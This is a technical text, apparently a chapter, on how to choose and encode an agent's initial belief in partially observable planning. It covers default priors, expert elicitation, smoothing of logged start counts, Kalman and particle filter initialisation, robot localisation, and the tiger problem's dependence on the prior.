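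José Bernardo's reference priors maximise the information that an experiment is expected to add, so that the data influence the result as much as possible. Kass and Wasserman note that this method gives Jeffreys's prior in regular problems with a single unknown quantity, and the uniform distribution on a finite set of states.

These methods therefore do little to help choose b0 when there are finitely many states. The reference prior on the states is uniform, and Jeffreys's prior on the unknown frequencies treats all states alike, so it also gives each state the same probability before any data. Jeffreys's prior does affect how much each logged start later changes b0.

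On an unbounded space, the methods can give an improper prior, one that does not add up to 1, such as a constant density along an infinite road. Statisticians often accept this if the data soon produce a proper distribution. An agent that must act before seeing any data cannot, because it cannot calculate an expected return from such a prior. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, warn that using a very wide but proper prior instead can be more dangerous. When the constant prior fails to give a proper result, the wide one gives an answer that depends on the chosen width, which makes the failure harder to notice.

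For discrete sets, an alternative is a 2015 method by Villa and Walker that gives each value a probability according to how much information an analyst would lose by removing it from the set. *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces* (2026) extends the method to continuous quantities, where in one dimension it again gives Jeffreys's prior. If two starting states produce nearly the same observations, removing one loses little information, so the method tends to give both little probability, even though the agent may need to act very differently in each.

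Kass and Wasserman conclude that relying on any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns, and an agent choosing its first action has no sample at all. A default can still provide a common standard. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo presents reference priors as consensus standards for scientific communication, not as descriptions of anyone's belief. This is a good reason to use a uniform b0 when comparing two planners in a published benchmark, but a weaker reason to use one for a robot in a particular building.

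### Asking experts

People who know the environment can often supply information that the formulas lack. Designers can ask a maintenance engineer how many of the next 100 repair calls will involve real faults, and how many recorded calls it would take to change her mind. If she answers 75 and 20, her opinion counts as 20 past calls, 15 of them with real faults. If a log then shows 20 faults in 40 calls, the combined estimate is 35 in 60, or 0.58.

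The wording of the question affects the answer. If asked how often the machine breaks, an engineer might say 25%, which leaves out the effect of the call. Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so it helps to ask them for a surprising outcome as well as a typical one.

When experts disagree about the starting state, an agent's designer can combine their probabilities with an arithmetic or a geometric average. If one expert gives "broken" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the arithmetic average is 0.7, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.75. In a statistical problem involving two correlated quantities, Berger and colleagues report that the arithmetic average of two standard priors was worse than either prior alone, while the geometric average was the best general choice. For starting states, however, the geometric average has a serious weakness: if one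 expert gives a state probability 0, the average is also 0, whatever the others believe. The arithmetic average stays above 0 as long as any expert thinks the state is possible.

Bayesians have long disagreed about whether a prior may rest on opinion. Subjective Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, regard a probability as a person's degree of belief. On this view, two people with the same information can reasonably hold different priors, and neither needs a special formula for ignorance. Jaynes objected that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and he wrote that personal probability belonged to psychology. He still considered an engineer's judgement about a machine's reliability, based on stresses and wear, to be as good as experimental evidence, but he thought the analysis should use the facts behind that judgement.

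Jaynes's standard is useful for designers because a prior with written reasons is easier to correct than a bare number. It is difficult to meet in full because, as Jaynes admitted, some information is too vague to turn into mathematics, such as the news that a respected colleague was pleased by a suggestion. In 1968 he thought maximum entropy might be the final answer for discrete priors, but the summary of *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his later book, calls turning information into priors the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

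According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys first held that evidence justifies exactly one probability, but later came to treat the choice of prior as a convention, like a unit of measurement. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, defends formal methods of this kind but urges more caution about casual ones. Adopting a uniform prior without considering how the states are divided is a casual method.

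The dispute matters less when an agent starts many times in the same environment, because its designers can eventually tell whose prior was better from how often each starting state occurs. A probe landing on an unexplored moon, for example, starts only once, so its designers have no such record and have to defend their choice of prior in advance.

### Counting logged starts

Suppose a log records 40 starts over five states, with counts of 20, 10, 6, 4 and 0. The raw frequencies give the last state probability 0, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 40 starts. The usual correction adds the same small amount a to each count before dividing, so with n starts and m states:

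b0(s) = (count of s + a) / (n + m·a)

Laplace's rule, which follows from a uniform prior on the unknown frequencies, sets a = 1. Jeffreys's prior sets a = 1/2. Berger and colleagues recommend roughly a = 1/m as a general choice.

The corrected estimate equals a mixture of the raw frequencies and a uniform distribution, with weight m·a / (n + m·a) on the uniform part. The table gives this weight for the log and for an example from Berger and colleagues with three observations in 1,000 categories.

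| Rule | Added to each count | Unseen state, 40 starts | Uniform share, 40 starts over 5 states | Uniform share, 3 observations over 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/m | 1/m | 0.005 | 2.4% | 25% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.012 | 5.9% | 99.4% |
| Laplace | 1 | 0.022 | 11.1% | 99.7% |

The rules differ modestly with 40 starts over five states, but with three observations in 1,000 categories, the choice of rule almost entirely determines the estimates. If two of the observations fall in one category and the third in another, Jeffreys's prior gives these two categories a combined probability of only 0.008, because it adds 1/2 to the count of each of the 998 empty ones. The 1/m rule gives them about 0.5 and 0.25. For a robot in a building with 1,000 rooms, the 1/m rule suits starts that cluster around a few charging docks. Flatter estimates such as Jeffreys's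 are closer to the truth if people leave the robot all over the building. Three starts are not enough to tell which is the case.

None of the estimates of the unseen state's probability shows how uncertain that probability is. Its 95% upper bound is 7.2%, more than three times Laplace's estimate, because a state with that probability would still be absent from a log of 40 starts 5% of the time. If starting in that state would be dangerous, the designer should take this bound into account when planning.

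How the designer divides the states matters here too. If the unseen state is a corridor of ten rooms, and the designer lists each room separately, Laplace's rule raises the corridor's total probability from 0.022 to 0.185 without any new evidence. In the 1990s, the statistician Peter Walley proposed a model that avoids this. It adds a fixed total number of imaginary observations, often one or two, and considers every way of distributing them among the states. With one imaginary observation, the corridor's probability lies between 0 and 1/41, or 2.4%, however many rooms it has. However, the agent now has a set of priors and needs a way to plan with all of them.

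Maximum entropy can go badly wrong when applied to the whole sequence of starting states in a log. A LessWrong discussion, *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, describes a "poorly informed robot" from Jaynes's book, which gives every possible sequence of N two-way results the same probability. This makes the results independent, so the robot still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 on the next trial, however lopsided the record. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate instead moves towards the observed frequency.

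### Logs with hidden or few starts

The log may contain only what the agent observed at the start, not the state itself. For example, the earlier robot's noisy sensor reads "open" with probability 0.6 at an open door and 0.2 at a closed one. Suppose 16 of its 40 first readings were "open". Counting readings as states would suggest that the door starts open 40% of the time. Once we allow for the sensor's errors, the frequency p of starting open must satisfy 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4, so the estimate is 50%. Its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 88%, much wider than the 35% to 65% we would get from 40 direct records of the door's state, half of them open.

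If the sensor's error rates are also unknown, they have to be estimated from the same data. Six and colleagues do this, learning every part of the model together from partly observed runs. This is harder because an error in one part can hide an error in another. For instance, either more open doors at the start or a sensor that reads "open" more often can explain the same first readings.

When estimating b0, a long run does not make up for having few runs. A single log of 10,000 steps may be enough to estimate the transition probabilities precisely, but it contains one starting state, and b0 affects the log's probability only through that state. Even if the agent could identify that state with certainty, it would have a sample of one. With five possible states, Laplace's rule would then assign 2/6 to the observed state and 1/6 to each of the others. Forty runs of ten steps each would provide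 far more evidence about the distribution of starting states.

The one exception is when future agents will join the same process at arbitrary moments. Every step of the long run is then a possible starting point, so the share of time spent in each state estimates the prior. Consecutive steps resemble each other, so 10,000 steps provide less information than 10,000 independent starts. If an agent instead begins each run after a reset, the later steps give no information about which states a reset produces.

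The log may also omit some kinds of starts. If a robot crashes before writing its first record whenever it starts upside down, the log will contain no upside-down starts. Laboratory tests may likewise miss starts that are common in homes. Correcting the counts cannot fix either omission, so the log has to be compared with other evidence, such as records kept by the people who retrieved the robots.

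### Mixing in a uniform share

Whatever method produced the best guess g, the designer can protect against its gaps by mixing it with a uniform distribution over the m listed states:

b0(s) = (1 − ε) · g(s) + ε/m

If an expert's guess for five states is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0), mixing in a uniform distribution with weight ε = 0.05 changes it to (0.58, 0.295, 0.105, 0.01, 0.01), so no state has probability 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley would reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone makes false or true. A designer can also assign 0 to physically impossible states.

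A larger share lets the agent recover faster. Suppose it started in the fourth state, the state stays fixed, and each reading triples the odds of the true state against the expert's favourite, as in the door example. With a 5% share, those odds start at 1 to 58, and four readings make the true state the more probable of the two. With a share a hundred times smaller, it would take eight. *Beliefs* similarly recommends a diffuse initial belief when information is lacking, because a strong belief in the wrong region can spoil estimates even after many observations.

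If the guess was right, using the mixture does little harm. It lowers the probability of any state by at most a fraction ε. It moves the belief by an L1 distance of 0.05 in the example and no more than 2ε in general, which also limits how much return the agent can lose by planning with the mixture. The agent can still lose return when a small probability changes its action. In the robot-arm example, any probability of a failed reset above 3.9% made checking first worthwhile. If the resets never failed, a designer who set that probability at 5% would waste 1.25 minutes on every run.

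In a large state space, a uniform share gives each state very little probability. Spreading 5% over the 12,500 states of the underwater vehicle described earlier leaves 0.000004 for each, and the true state would need 11 such readings to become more probable than the favoured one. Most of the 5% would also go to states that no plausible failure produces. It is better to divide the share between likely failures, such as a position left over from the previous run, and to spread only a small remainder evenly. How that remainder is distributed still depends on how the designer defined the states, so a floor with 20 rooms gets ten times as much of it as a floor with two.

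### Checking what the prior predicts

A prior over hidden states implies probabilities for things the agent can observe. Suppose the repair agent begins with a test that reports a fault in 80% of broken machines and 10% of working ones. If the prior for "broken" is 0.75, the first test should report a fault with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625. If the designer had forgotten to condition on the call and used a prior of 0.25, that probability would be 0.275.

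Records of 40 past calls could easily distinguish these two priors. The prior of 0.75 predicts 25 reported faults, give or take about 3, and the prior of 0.25 predicts 11. A count of 26 would fit the first but not the second. A count of 38 would fit neither, and changing the prior could not fix the mismatch, because a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time even if every machine were broken. The test's assumed error rates would then be more likely to be wrong.

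The designer should make this comparison with records that were not used to set the prior, since a prior fitted to 40 calls will agree with those calls. If there are no records, the designer can draw a few dozen starting states from the prior and show them to someone who knows the environment. Impossible states, such as a robot facing a wall it could never have parked against or two values that never occur together, are easier to spot in examples than in a table of probabilities.

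Agreement between predicted and observed readings is only limited evidence for a prior. In the corridor with three identical doors, a prior that puts the robot in front of the first door predicts the same first reading as one that divides the probability equally between all three. To distinguish them, the designer has to compare their predictions over several moves, because the uneven spacing of the doors affects only the later readings.

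## Entering the prior into a filter, or waiting for a first observation

A designer has to enter the chosen prior in the form the filter stores. A discrete filter stores a probability for every state, a Kalman filter stores a mean and a variance, and a particle filter stores a set of sampled states. A prior that works well in one form can fail in another. Sometimes the agent can instead wait for an informative observation and build its first belief from that.

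### Three ways to store a prior

Suppose a robot starts somewhere on a 50 m by 50 m floor. Its state is its pose, meaning its position and the direction it faces. If we divide the floor into half-metre squares and the directions into ten-degree intervals, we get 100 × 100 × 36 = 360,000 cells.

A probability vector has one entry for each cell. For a known start, one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. For a uniform prior, every entry is 1/360,000. The vector can represent any prior over the cells, but the filter has to update all 360,000 entries at every step. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, Kurniawati uses a smaller vector of this kind for a robot on a square grid.

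A Gaussian needs only a mean and a variance for each coordinate, plus the covariances between them, but it has a single peak. If the robot starts at one of two docks 40 m apart, the mean falls halfway between them, where the robot never starts. For this reason, robots using Kalman filters typically need to know their starting position, as Fox, Burgard and colleagues (1999) note in *Monte Carlo Localization*.

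A particle filter starts with equally weighted samples from the prior. The designer places them close together if the start is known and scatters them over the floor if it is not. Particles can represent several peaks, and the computation needed for an update depends on the number of particles instead of the number of cells.

The average of a scattered set of particles gives little information about where the robot is. In a small demonstration in *A Fast Robot Localization Method Based on Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026), 3,000 uniformly scattered particles gave an initial position estimate near the centre of the map, as they would have wherever the robot was. A planner that used only this average would act as if the robot were in the middle of the floor.

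### A wrong mean and a small variance

The initial variance determines how quickly a Kalman filter corrects a wrong initial mean. Suppose a quantity follows a random walk, so that it changes by a random amount with variance 1 at each step, and the sensor's error has variance 4. If the filter's current variance is P, one step works as follows:

1. Predict. Leave the mean unchanged and raise the variance to P + 1.
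2. Compute the gain, K = (P + 1) / (P + 5), which is the predicted variance divided by the sum of that variance and the sensor's.
3. Update. Move the mean a fraction K of the way towards the reading, and reduce the variance to (1 − K)(P + 1).

On average, each reading multiplies the error in the mean by 1 − K, where K is the gain. If the initial variance is 0, the first gain is 1/5, so a starting error of 10 falls to 8. If the initial variance is 100, the first gain is 101/105, and the same error falls to 0.4.

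| Readings | Expected error, initial variance 0 | Reported standard deviation | Expected error, initial variance 100 | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.11 | 0.17 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.23 | 0.06 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 1.26 |

After one reading, the filter that started with variance 0 is wrong by about nine of its own standard deviations, so a safety margin of three standard deviations would not protect the agent. The mistake is visible in the first reading, which is on average 10 away from the prediction, while the filter's variances imply a typical gap of 2.2. Software that records these gaps can therefore warn the designer.

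A large initial variance does little harm by comparison. If the initial mean is exactly right, a variance of 100 raises the typical error after one reading from 0.9 to 1.9, because the filter replaces a good estimate with a noisy reading. By the fifth reading, the two filters are almost equally accurate.

The filter with variance 0 recovers only because the prediction step adds 1 to its variance. If the quantity never changes, as with a fixed error in a gauge, the process variance is also 0. The gain is then 0 at every step, so the error stays at 10 while the filter's reported standard deviation stays at 0. A tiny positive initial variance reduces the error only slowly. With a variance of 0.01, halving the error would take 400 readings.

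*Estimation of market efficiency process within time-varying autoregressive models* (2023) attributes filter divergence to the same combination of a misleading initial estimate and a small variance. It sets the filter's starting values from known upper and lower limits on the unknown quantities. For a robot somewhere along a 50 m corridor, a uniform prior between the two ends has a mean of 25 m and a variance of 50²/12 ≈ 208 m², and a designer can enter both values directly.

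### Starting with an infinite variance

A designer who knows no limits on the starting state may want a variance so large that the initial mean has no influence. The usual shortcut is to set the mean to 0 and the variance to a large number, such as 10⁷ in an example from Helske's (2016) paper on the statistics package *KFAS*. Doan (2009) explains in *Practical Issues with State Space Models with Mixed Stationary and Non-Stationary Dynamics* why this usually gives a good mean but can give a bad variance.

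Let the initial variance in the random-walk example be κ. The first gain is (κ + 1)/(κ + 5), which approaches 1 as κ grows, so the mean approaches the first reading. The variance after that reading is 4(κ + 1)/(κ + 5), which approaches the sensor variance of 4. Both limits make sense because the first reading is then all the agent knows about the state.

Software often computes the new variance by subtraction, as (κ + 1) − (κ + 1)²/(κ + 5). When κ is very large, the two terms are huge and nearly equal. A computer keeps only about 15 digits of each, and Doan warns that the result can be 0 once κ exceeds about 10¹⁵ times the sensor's variance. The filter then treats a single noisy reading as certain, and if the quantity never changes, the estimate stays at that reading.

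In this example, the designer can easily avoid the problem, since any κ from 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ gives a variance very close to 4. Avoiding it is harder in a model with many quantities on different scales, where a κ large enough for one may be too large for another. Comparing the means from several values of κ may not reveal the problem, because the variance is more sensitive to rounding than the mean is.

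Exact diffuse initialisation avoids choosing κ. It splits the variance into an infinite part and a finite part, κP∞ + P∗, and takes the limit as κ goes to infinity before computing any numbers. The random walk starts with P∞ = 1 and P∗ = 0. The prediction step changes P∗ to 1, and the first reading changes P∞ to 0 and P∗ to 4. The ordinary filter is used from then on, with a gain of 5/9 at the next reading.

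With several unknowns, P∞ is a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each unknown quantity and 0 elsewhere, and P∗ holds the finite variances of the others. A robot that knows its speed but not its position can use an infinite variance for position alone. If it knows neither and its sensor measures only position, it needs two readings before both variances are finite.

*Estimation, Filtering, and Smoothing in State Space Models* (Ansley and Kohn) transforms the data to remove the effect of the unknown start and proves that this is equivalent to using a diffuse prior. *The Diffuse Kalman Filter* (De Jong, 1991) extends the filter to arbitrarily large initial variances with little extra computation. *Exact initial Kalman filtering and smoothing for nonstationary time series models* (Koopman, 1997) gives an exact way to initialize the filter. *Filtering and smoothing of state vector for diffuse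 state-space models* (Koopman and Durbin, 2003) gives exact formulas for several observed series at once.

Snyder and Saligari, in *Kalman Filtering*, accept that the usual filter fails with infinite variances but argue that the complex filters built to avoid this failure were largely unwarranted. *On-line learning of dynamic systems* (2025) rewrites the update to use the inverse of the variance, which is 0 when the variance is infinite. In the random-walk example, the first reading then raises the inverse from 0 to 1/4.

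When a quantity tends to return to a long-run average, Doan recommends starting with its stationary variance instead of an infinite variance, which is the wrong choice in this case. For example, if the quantity keeps 90% of its distance from 0 at each step and then changes by a random amount with variance 1, its stationary variance is 5.3. The first reading should then get a weight of 57%, while an infinite variance would give it 100%.

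A planner cannot use a prior with infinite variance, or any other improper prior, so an agent that must act before enough readings have arrived needs a prior with finite variance.

### Too few particles for the floor

Suppose the designer scatters 10,000 particles uniformly over the 360,000 cells of the robot's floor. Each cell contains 0.028 particles on average, so the probability that the true cell contains no particles is e^(−0.028), or about 0.97. The prior gives every cell a positive probability, but the particle filter gives most of them 0. The designer would need about 1.1 million particles to have a 95% chance of placing at least one in the true cell.

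The robot may still find its pose when the cell is empty, because a nearby particle may fit the readings well enough. On average, about one particle lies within 1 m and 15° of the true pose, and there is a 35% chance that none does. A tolerant sensor model can use such a particle, and the random movement in the prediction step may then bring it closer to the true pose, but a precise sensor model gives it almost no weight.

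A more accurate sensor can therefore make the filter less accurate. In *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000) simulated a robot that had to locate an object with 1,000 particles. After 100 steps, the filter performed best with sensor noise of 10% to 20%, and worse with either less or more noise. In one failed run with a very accurate sensor, no particle was close to the object when the robot first saw it, and the final error was 394 cm, compared with 36 cm in a successful run of the same kind of task.

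Modeling the sensor as noisier than it was reduced these failures, but it also wasted information, and the resulting belief would have been wrong even with infinitely many particles.

Particles can also disappear while the agent is learning nothing. *Beliefs* gives the example of a lost cave explorer who can feel only the walls around him. His filter starts with one particle in every position that fits, and he then sits down to rest. Each update resamples the particles, drawing a new set at random from the old one. If there are many positions, the first round loses about 37% of them on average. The filter eventually keeps only one position, which may be the wrong one, even though the explorer has received no new evidence. A robot that waits with its filter running has the same problem, so it should resample only when a reading has given the particles different weights.

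### Sampling around a landmark

The same chapter of Kochenderfer and colleagues' textbook suggests waiting for the sensors to detect a known landmark before creating any particles. In its example, a car measures its distance r to a landmark and the landmark's bearing θ, the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the landmark. The car could be anywhere on a ring around the landmark. At each point on the ring, however, the bearing determines which way the car must be facing. To draw one particle:

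1. Draw a distance r̂ and a bearing θ̂ from normal distributions centred on the measurements.
2. Draw the car's direction from the landmark, φ, uniformly from the full circle.
3. For a landmark at (x, y), place the particle at (x + r̂ cos φ, y + r̂ sin φ), with heading φ − θ̂ − π.

At a distance of 10 m, the ring is about 63 m long. Spreading ten thousand particles along it puts about 80 in each half-metre cell, all with nearly the right heading, compared with 0.028 per cell for the uniform scatter. This assumes that the whole ring is on the floor and that the measurements are precise. If the distance has an error with a standard deviation of half a metre, a half-metre-wide band along the middle of the ring still has about 30 particles per half-metre of length.

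The agent still needs a prior, because drawing φ uniformly assumes that, before seeing the landmark, the car was equally likely to be on every side of it. If previous runs show that the car starts on the west side four times as often as on the east, particles on the west should get four times the weight of particles on the east. The filter's first update should also leave out the landmark reading used to create the particles.

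Thrun and colleagues developed a general version of this approach. It draws poses that fit the latest reading and weights them by the previous belief. It worked well with as few as 50 particles when combined with ordinary sampling. The method needs a quick way to draw poses from a reading. This is easy when the reading gives a distance and a bearing, but for laser scans and camera images the team had to build a sampler from earlier data.

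If the filter misidentifies the landmark, it samples the ring of particles in the wrong place and may leave none near the true pose. If two landmarks look alike, the designer should sample a ring around each. Spreading a small share of the particles elsewhere guards against false detections.

A Kalman filter cannot use the ring, because the average of the positions on it is the landmark, where the car cannot be. The filter has to wait until the readings leave only one likely position. In another example from *Beliefs*, an agent that measures only distances needs three beacons to identify its position accurately.

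### When waiting does not work

Waiting is useful only if an informative observation will arrive without the agent acting. In Kurniawati's grid example, the robot receives readings only at the goal or close to one of two beacons. If it stood still anywhere else, it would never receive one. A robot facing a blank wall has the same problem, although turning on the spot may bring a landmark into view.

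The situation may also get worse while the agent waits. An underwater vehicle drifts with the current, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A doctor who waits for a test result may miss the period when treatment would have worked. In the crying baby problem, the carer receives a penalty of 10 for every step in which the baby is hungry, including steps spent waiting for a clearer sign. In such cases, the agent needs an initial belief it can act on immediately, even a diffuse one. A later section covers waiting as a safety measure.

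Waiting for a landmark before setting b0 can also complicate planning, because many of the solvers that Kurniawati reviews save computation by planning only for situations the agent can reach from a given b0. With these solvers, the agent has to either plan after the detection or prepare a plan for each kind of detection. A third option is to include waiting in the model as an action, so that the agent starts with the broad prior and the planner compares waiting with the other actions.

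Detecting nothing while waiting also provides some evidence. If the robot would normally see a landmark from half of the floor but sees none, it is more likely to be in the other half. An agent that starts a new filter at the first detection discards this information. The loss matters little if the detection is precise, but more if it leaves several poses possible.

### Robots with known and unknown starting poses

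Roboticists distinguish position tracking, which starts from a known pose, from global localisation, which starts from an unknown one. *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Dellaert, Fox and colleagues, 1999) introduced a particle filter that could locate a robot whose starting pose was unknown.

Fox and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from real robots, requiring the filter to process the readings in real time. In an office building, they scattered particles over all the free space. After the robot had moved about 1 m, two candidate positions remained because parts of the building looked alike. After another 2 m, only the correct one was left.

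When the robot's starting position was unknown, the older method, which stored a probability for every cell of a fine grid, was much slower than the particle filter. It took up to 120 seconds to process one scan during global localisation, while the particle filter took less than 3. Once the robot had found its position, the grid method could update only selected cells, and the two methods were about equally fast.

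The most accurate particle filters in these tests had between 1,000 and 5,000 particles. Smaller sets approximated the belief poorly, and larger ones took so long to update that the robot had to skip readings. The team also tried changing the number of particles during a run, adding more when the readings did not match the predictions. On data from a museum, this made no significant difference to position tracking, but it helped when the robot had to find its position from scratch or recover after the experimenters had shifted its position in the data.

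Uniform scattering is still common. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes spreading particles over the entire map as a typical start for global localisation, and *VLG-Loc* (2025), which locates robots on labelled floor maps, describes uniform sampling as the typical solution. In the textbook's demonstration with 3,000 particles, the estimate was close to the true position after three iterations, and the particles converged after four. This was one run on one map, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

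Recent systems still need more computation for an unknown start than for a known one. *Improving Indoor Localization Accuracy by Using an Efficient Implicit Neural Map Representation* (Kuang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) represents the map with a neural network so that the filter can quickly compare each particle with a laser scan. The system tracks the robot in real time once the filter has converged, but finding the robot from scratch takes many particles and runs only in near real time. On a public set of indoor recordings, it located the robot more accurately than filters that used conventional grid maps or earlier neural maps.

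Partial knowledge of the start can save some of this effort. Kruzhkov, Memmesheimer and Behnke (2025), in *OMCL*, let a person describe the robot's surroundings in a few words, such as "toilet, mirror, towel, sink". The system then scatters its particles uniformly over every part of the floor that has matching objects within 2 m on the map. They report that this speeds up global localisation, because spreading particles over the whole environment is inefficient.

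The description works like a landmark reading supplied by a person, and it can be wrong in the same way. If someone has moved the towel since the system made its map, the places that match the description may not include the robot's true position. Kruzhkov and colleagues warn that a filter given an incorrect start may diverge.

*Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (2025) tested methods for finding a robot's pose with no information about where it was. Each method ran 20 times for each of 16 poses, eight in each of two environments, for a total of 320 runs. A run succeeded if it estimated the pose to within 0.5 m and 30° in less than 30 seconds. The experimenters limited one comparison method, a particle filter, to 8,000 particles because more would have stalled its updates.

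The paper's own method, which tests a smaller set of plausible poses, had high success rates at most locations, including in a long corridor where many positions look alike. It did worse at a few poses that the robot's sensor could barely distinguish from others, and more particles would not help there. The robot would have to move to a more distinctive place or get information about its start from another source.

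## How the initial belief changes the plan

Once the filter has an initial belief, the agent can plan its first action. Different initial beliefs can lead to different plans, although a range of beliefs often leads to the same plan. A wrong initial belief does harm only if it changes the plan, and the harm depends on how the changed plan performs in the states that the agent thought unlikely.

### A menu of plans

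A plan specifies a first action, then a next action for each observation that could follow, and so on to the last step. Kaelbling et al. (1998) draw it as a policy tree. The tree's expected return depends on where the environment starts, and its alpha-vector α lists these returns, one for each starting state. An agent with initial belief b expects the average of the list, weighted by its belief:

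V(b) = b·α = Σ_s b(s) · α(s)

A plan's alpha-vector does not depend on the initial belief b0, which only supplies the weights on the vector's entries. The best return from b0 is the largest b0·α over the available plans. The initial belief therefore determines which plan is best without changing the set of plans available.

With two states, each plan's return is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one state. The best return follows the upper edge of all these lines, which makes it a convex function of the initial belief. For any two beliefs b and b′, and any λ between 0 and 1:

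V(λb + (1 − λ)b′) ≤ λV(b) + (1 − λ)V(b′)

This inequality describes the value of information. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether the environment starts according to b or b′. The right-hand side is the best return for an agent that is told the result, and the left-hand side is the best return for one that isn't. The informed agent can follow the plan it would have used without knowing the result, so it can't do worse.

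An agent that is certain of a bad state can have a lower expected return than one that is uncertain. In the crying baby problem, for example, a carer who is sure that the baby is hungry expects a lower return than one who is unsure. The convexity of the value function implies only that the expected return under uncertainty is no higher than the average of the expected returns when each state is known, weighted by the probability of each state.

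A policy that maps beliefs to actions can be used with any initial belief, because b0 only determines the belief the agent starts from. A policy tree responds directly to observations, so it suits only some initial beliefs. In *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2024) stress that a policy that responds to observations also depends on the prior.

### The tiger problem

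In the tiger problem, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The problem comes from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, according to package documentation on R-universe, a repository of R software. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10 and opening the tiger door gives −100, the same rewards as in pomdp_py, a Python library for POMDPs. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. In the version used here, opening a door ends the problem and future rewards are not discounted.

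Each "left" reading multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each "right" reading divides them by the same number. The agent therefore needs to remember only its initial belief and the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings.

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 and listens until one side has k more observations than the other. It then opens the other door and finds the treasure with probability P = 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ). On average, it listens k(2P − 1)/0.7 times. Its expected return is 110P − 100 minus the total penalty for listening.

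| Lead required | Probability of finding the treasure | Average number of readings | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open at once) | 0.5 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.19 |

If the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the tiger is behind each door, its best plan is to listen until it has heard three more growls from one door than from the other, then open the door with fewer growls. This plan has an expected reward of 5.16. An agent that knew where the tiger was would get 10, so knowing the starting state adds 4.84.

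Now suppose the agent starts with probability 0.99 on "tiger left". Opening the right-hand door at once has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If the agent listens first, it hears "left" 84.3% of the time and then opens the right-hand door. Even if it could collect the full 10 every time it heard "right", its expected return would be only 8.835 after subtracting the penalty for listening. It should therefore open the door without listening.

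Between these two cases, the best plan requires a smaller lead for the side the agent already suspects. The table shows the alpha-vector of each plan that is best for some probability of "tiger left" of at least 50%.

| Plan | Return, tiger left | Return, tiger right | Best when "left" has probability | Return if each side is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen until either side leads by 3 | 5.16 | 5.16 | up to 65% | 5.16 |
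| Listen until left leads by 2 or right by 3 | 6.60 | 2.53 | 65–76% | 4.56 |
| Listen until left leads by 2 or right by 4 | 7.05 | 1.13 | 76–91% | 4.09 |
| Listen until left leads by 1 or right by 4 | 8.49 | −13.85 | 91–95% | −2.68 |
| Listen until left leads by 1 or right by 5 | 8.56 | −15.04 | 95–98% | −3.24 |
| Open the right door at once | 10 | −100 | above 98.3% | −45 |

Five more plans mirror the last five with the sides swapped, making eleven in all. The first plan is best for every belief from 35% to 65%, so an error within that range doesn't reduce the expected reward. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, starting at 90% instead of 50% reduces the expected reward by only about 1. Starting at 92% reduces it by nearly 8, because the agent opens the right-hand door after a single "left" reading.

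### False certainty and needless caution

An agent loses return when it follows the plan that is best for a wrong initial belief. Suppose the tiger is on either side equally often, but the agent starts out 99% sure it is on the left. The agent opens the right door at once and gets −45 on average, which is 50.16 less than the 5.16 it would get from the best plan. The reverse error loses much less. If the tiger is on the left 99% of the time and the agent starts out thinking both sides are equally likely, it gets 5.16 instead of 8.9, a loss of 3.74.

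The gap is also large in the worst single case for each plan. If the tiger is behind the right door, opening that door at once earns 105.16 less than listening for a lead of three. If the tiger is on the left, listening earns 4.84 less than opening the right door. Between these two plans, opening at once is better only if the tiger is on the right less than 4.4% of the time. (Compared with an agent that knew the tiger was on the right, the falsely certain agent would lose 110.)

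This asymmetry comes from the rewards, not from Bayes' rule. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 10 instead of 100, the best plan from a belief of 0.5 would wait for a lead of two and be worth 6.71. False certainty would then lose at most 16.71 against that plan, and needless caution 3.29. Caution also loses little here because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens.

To compare two initial beliefs fairly, a designer has to evaluate both plans on the same realistic set of starts, because the returns the planner predicts don't show which belief is better. The planner predicts a return of 8.9 when it starts with a belief of 0.99 that the tiger is on one side, and 5.16 when it starts with 0.5. A designer who went by predicted return would therefore choose the overconfident prior, even if the tiger was on either side equally often.

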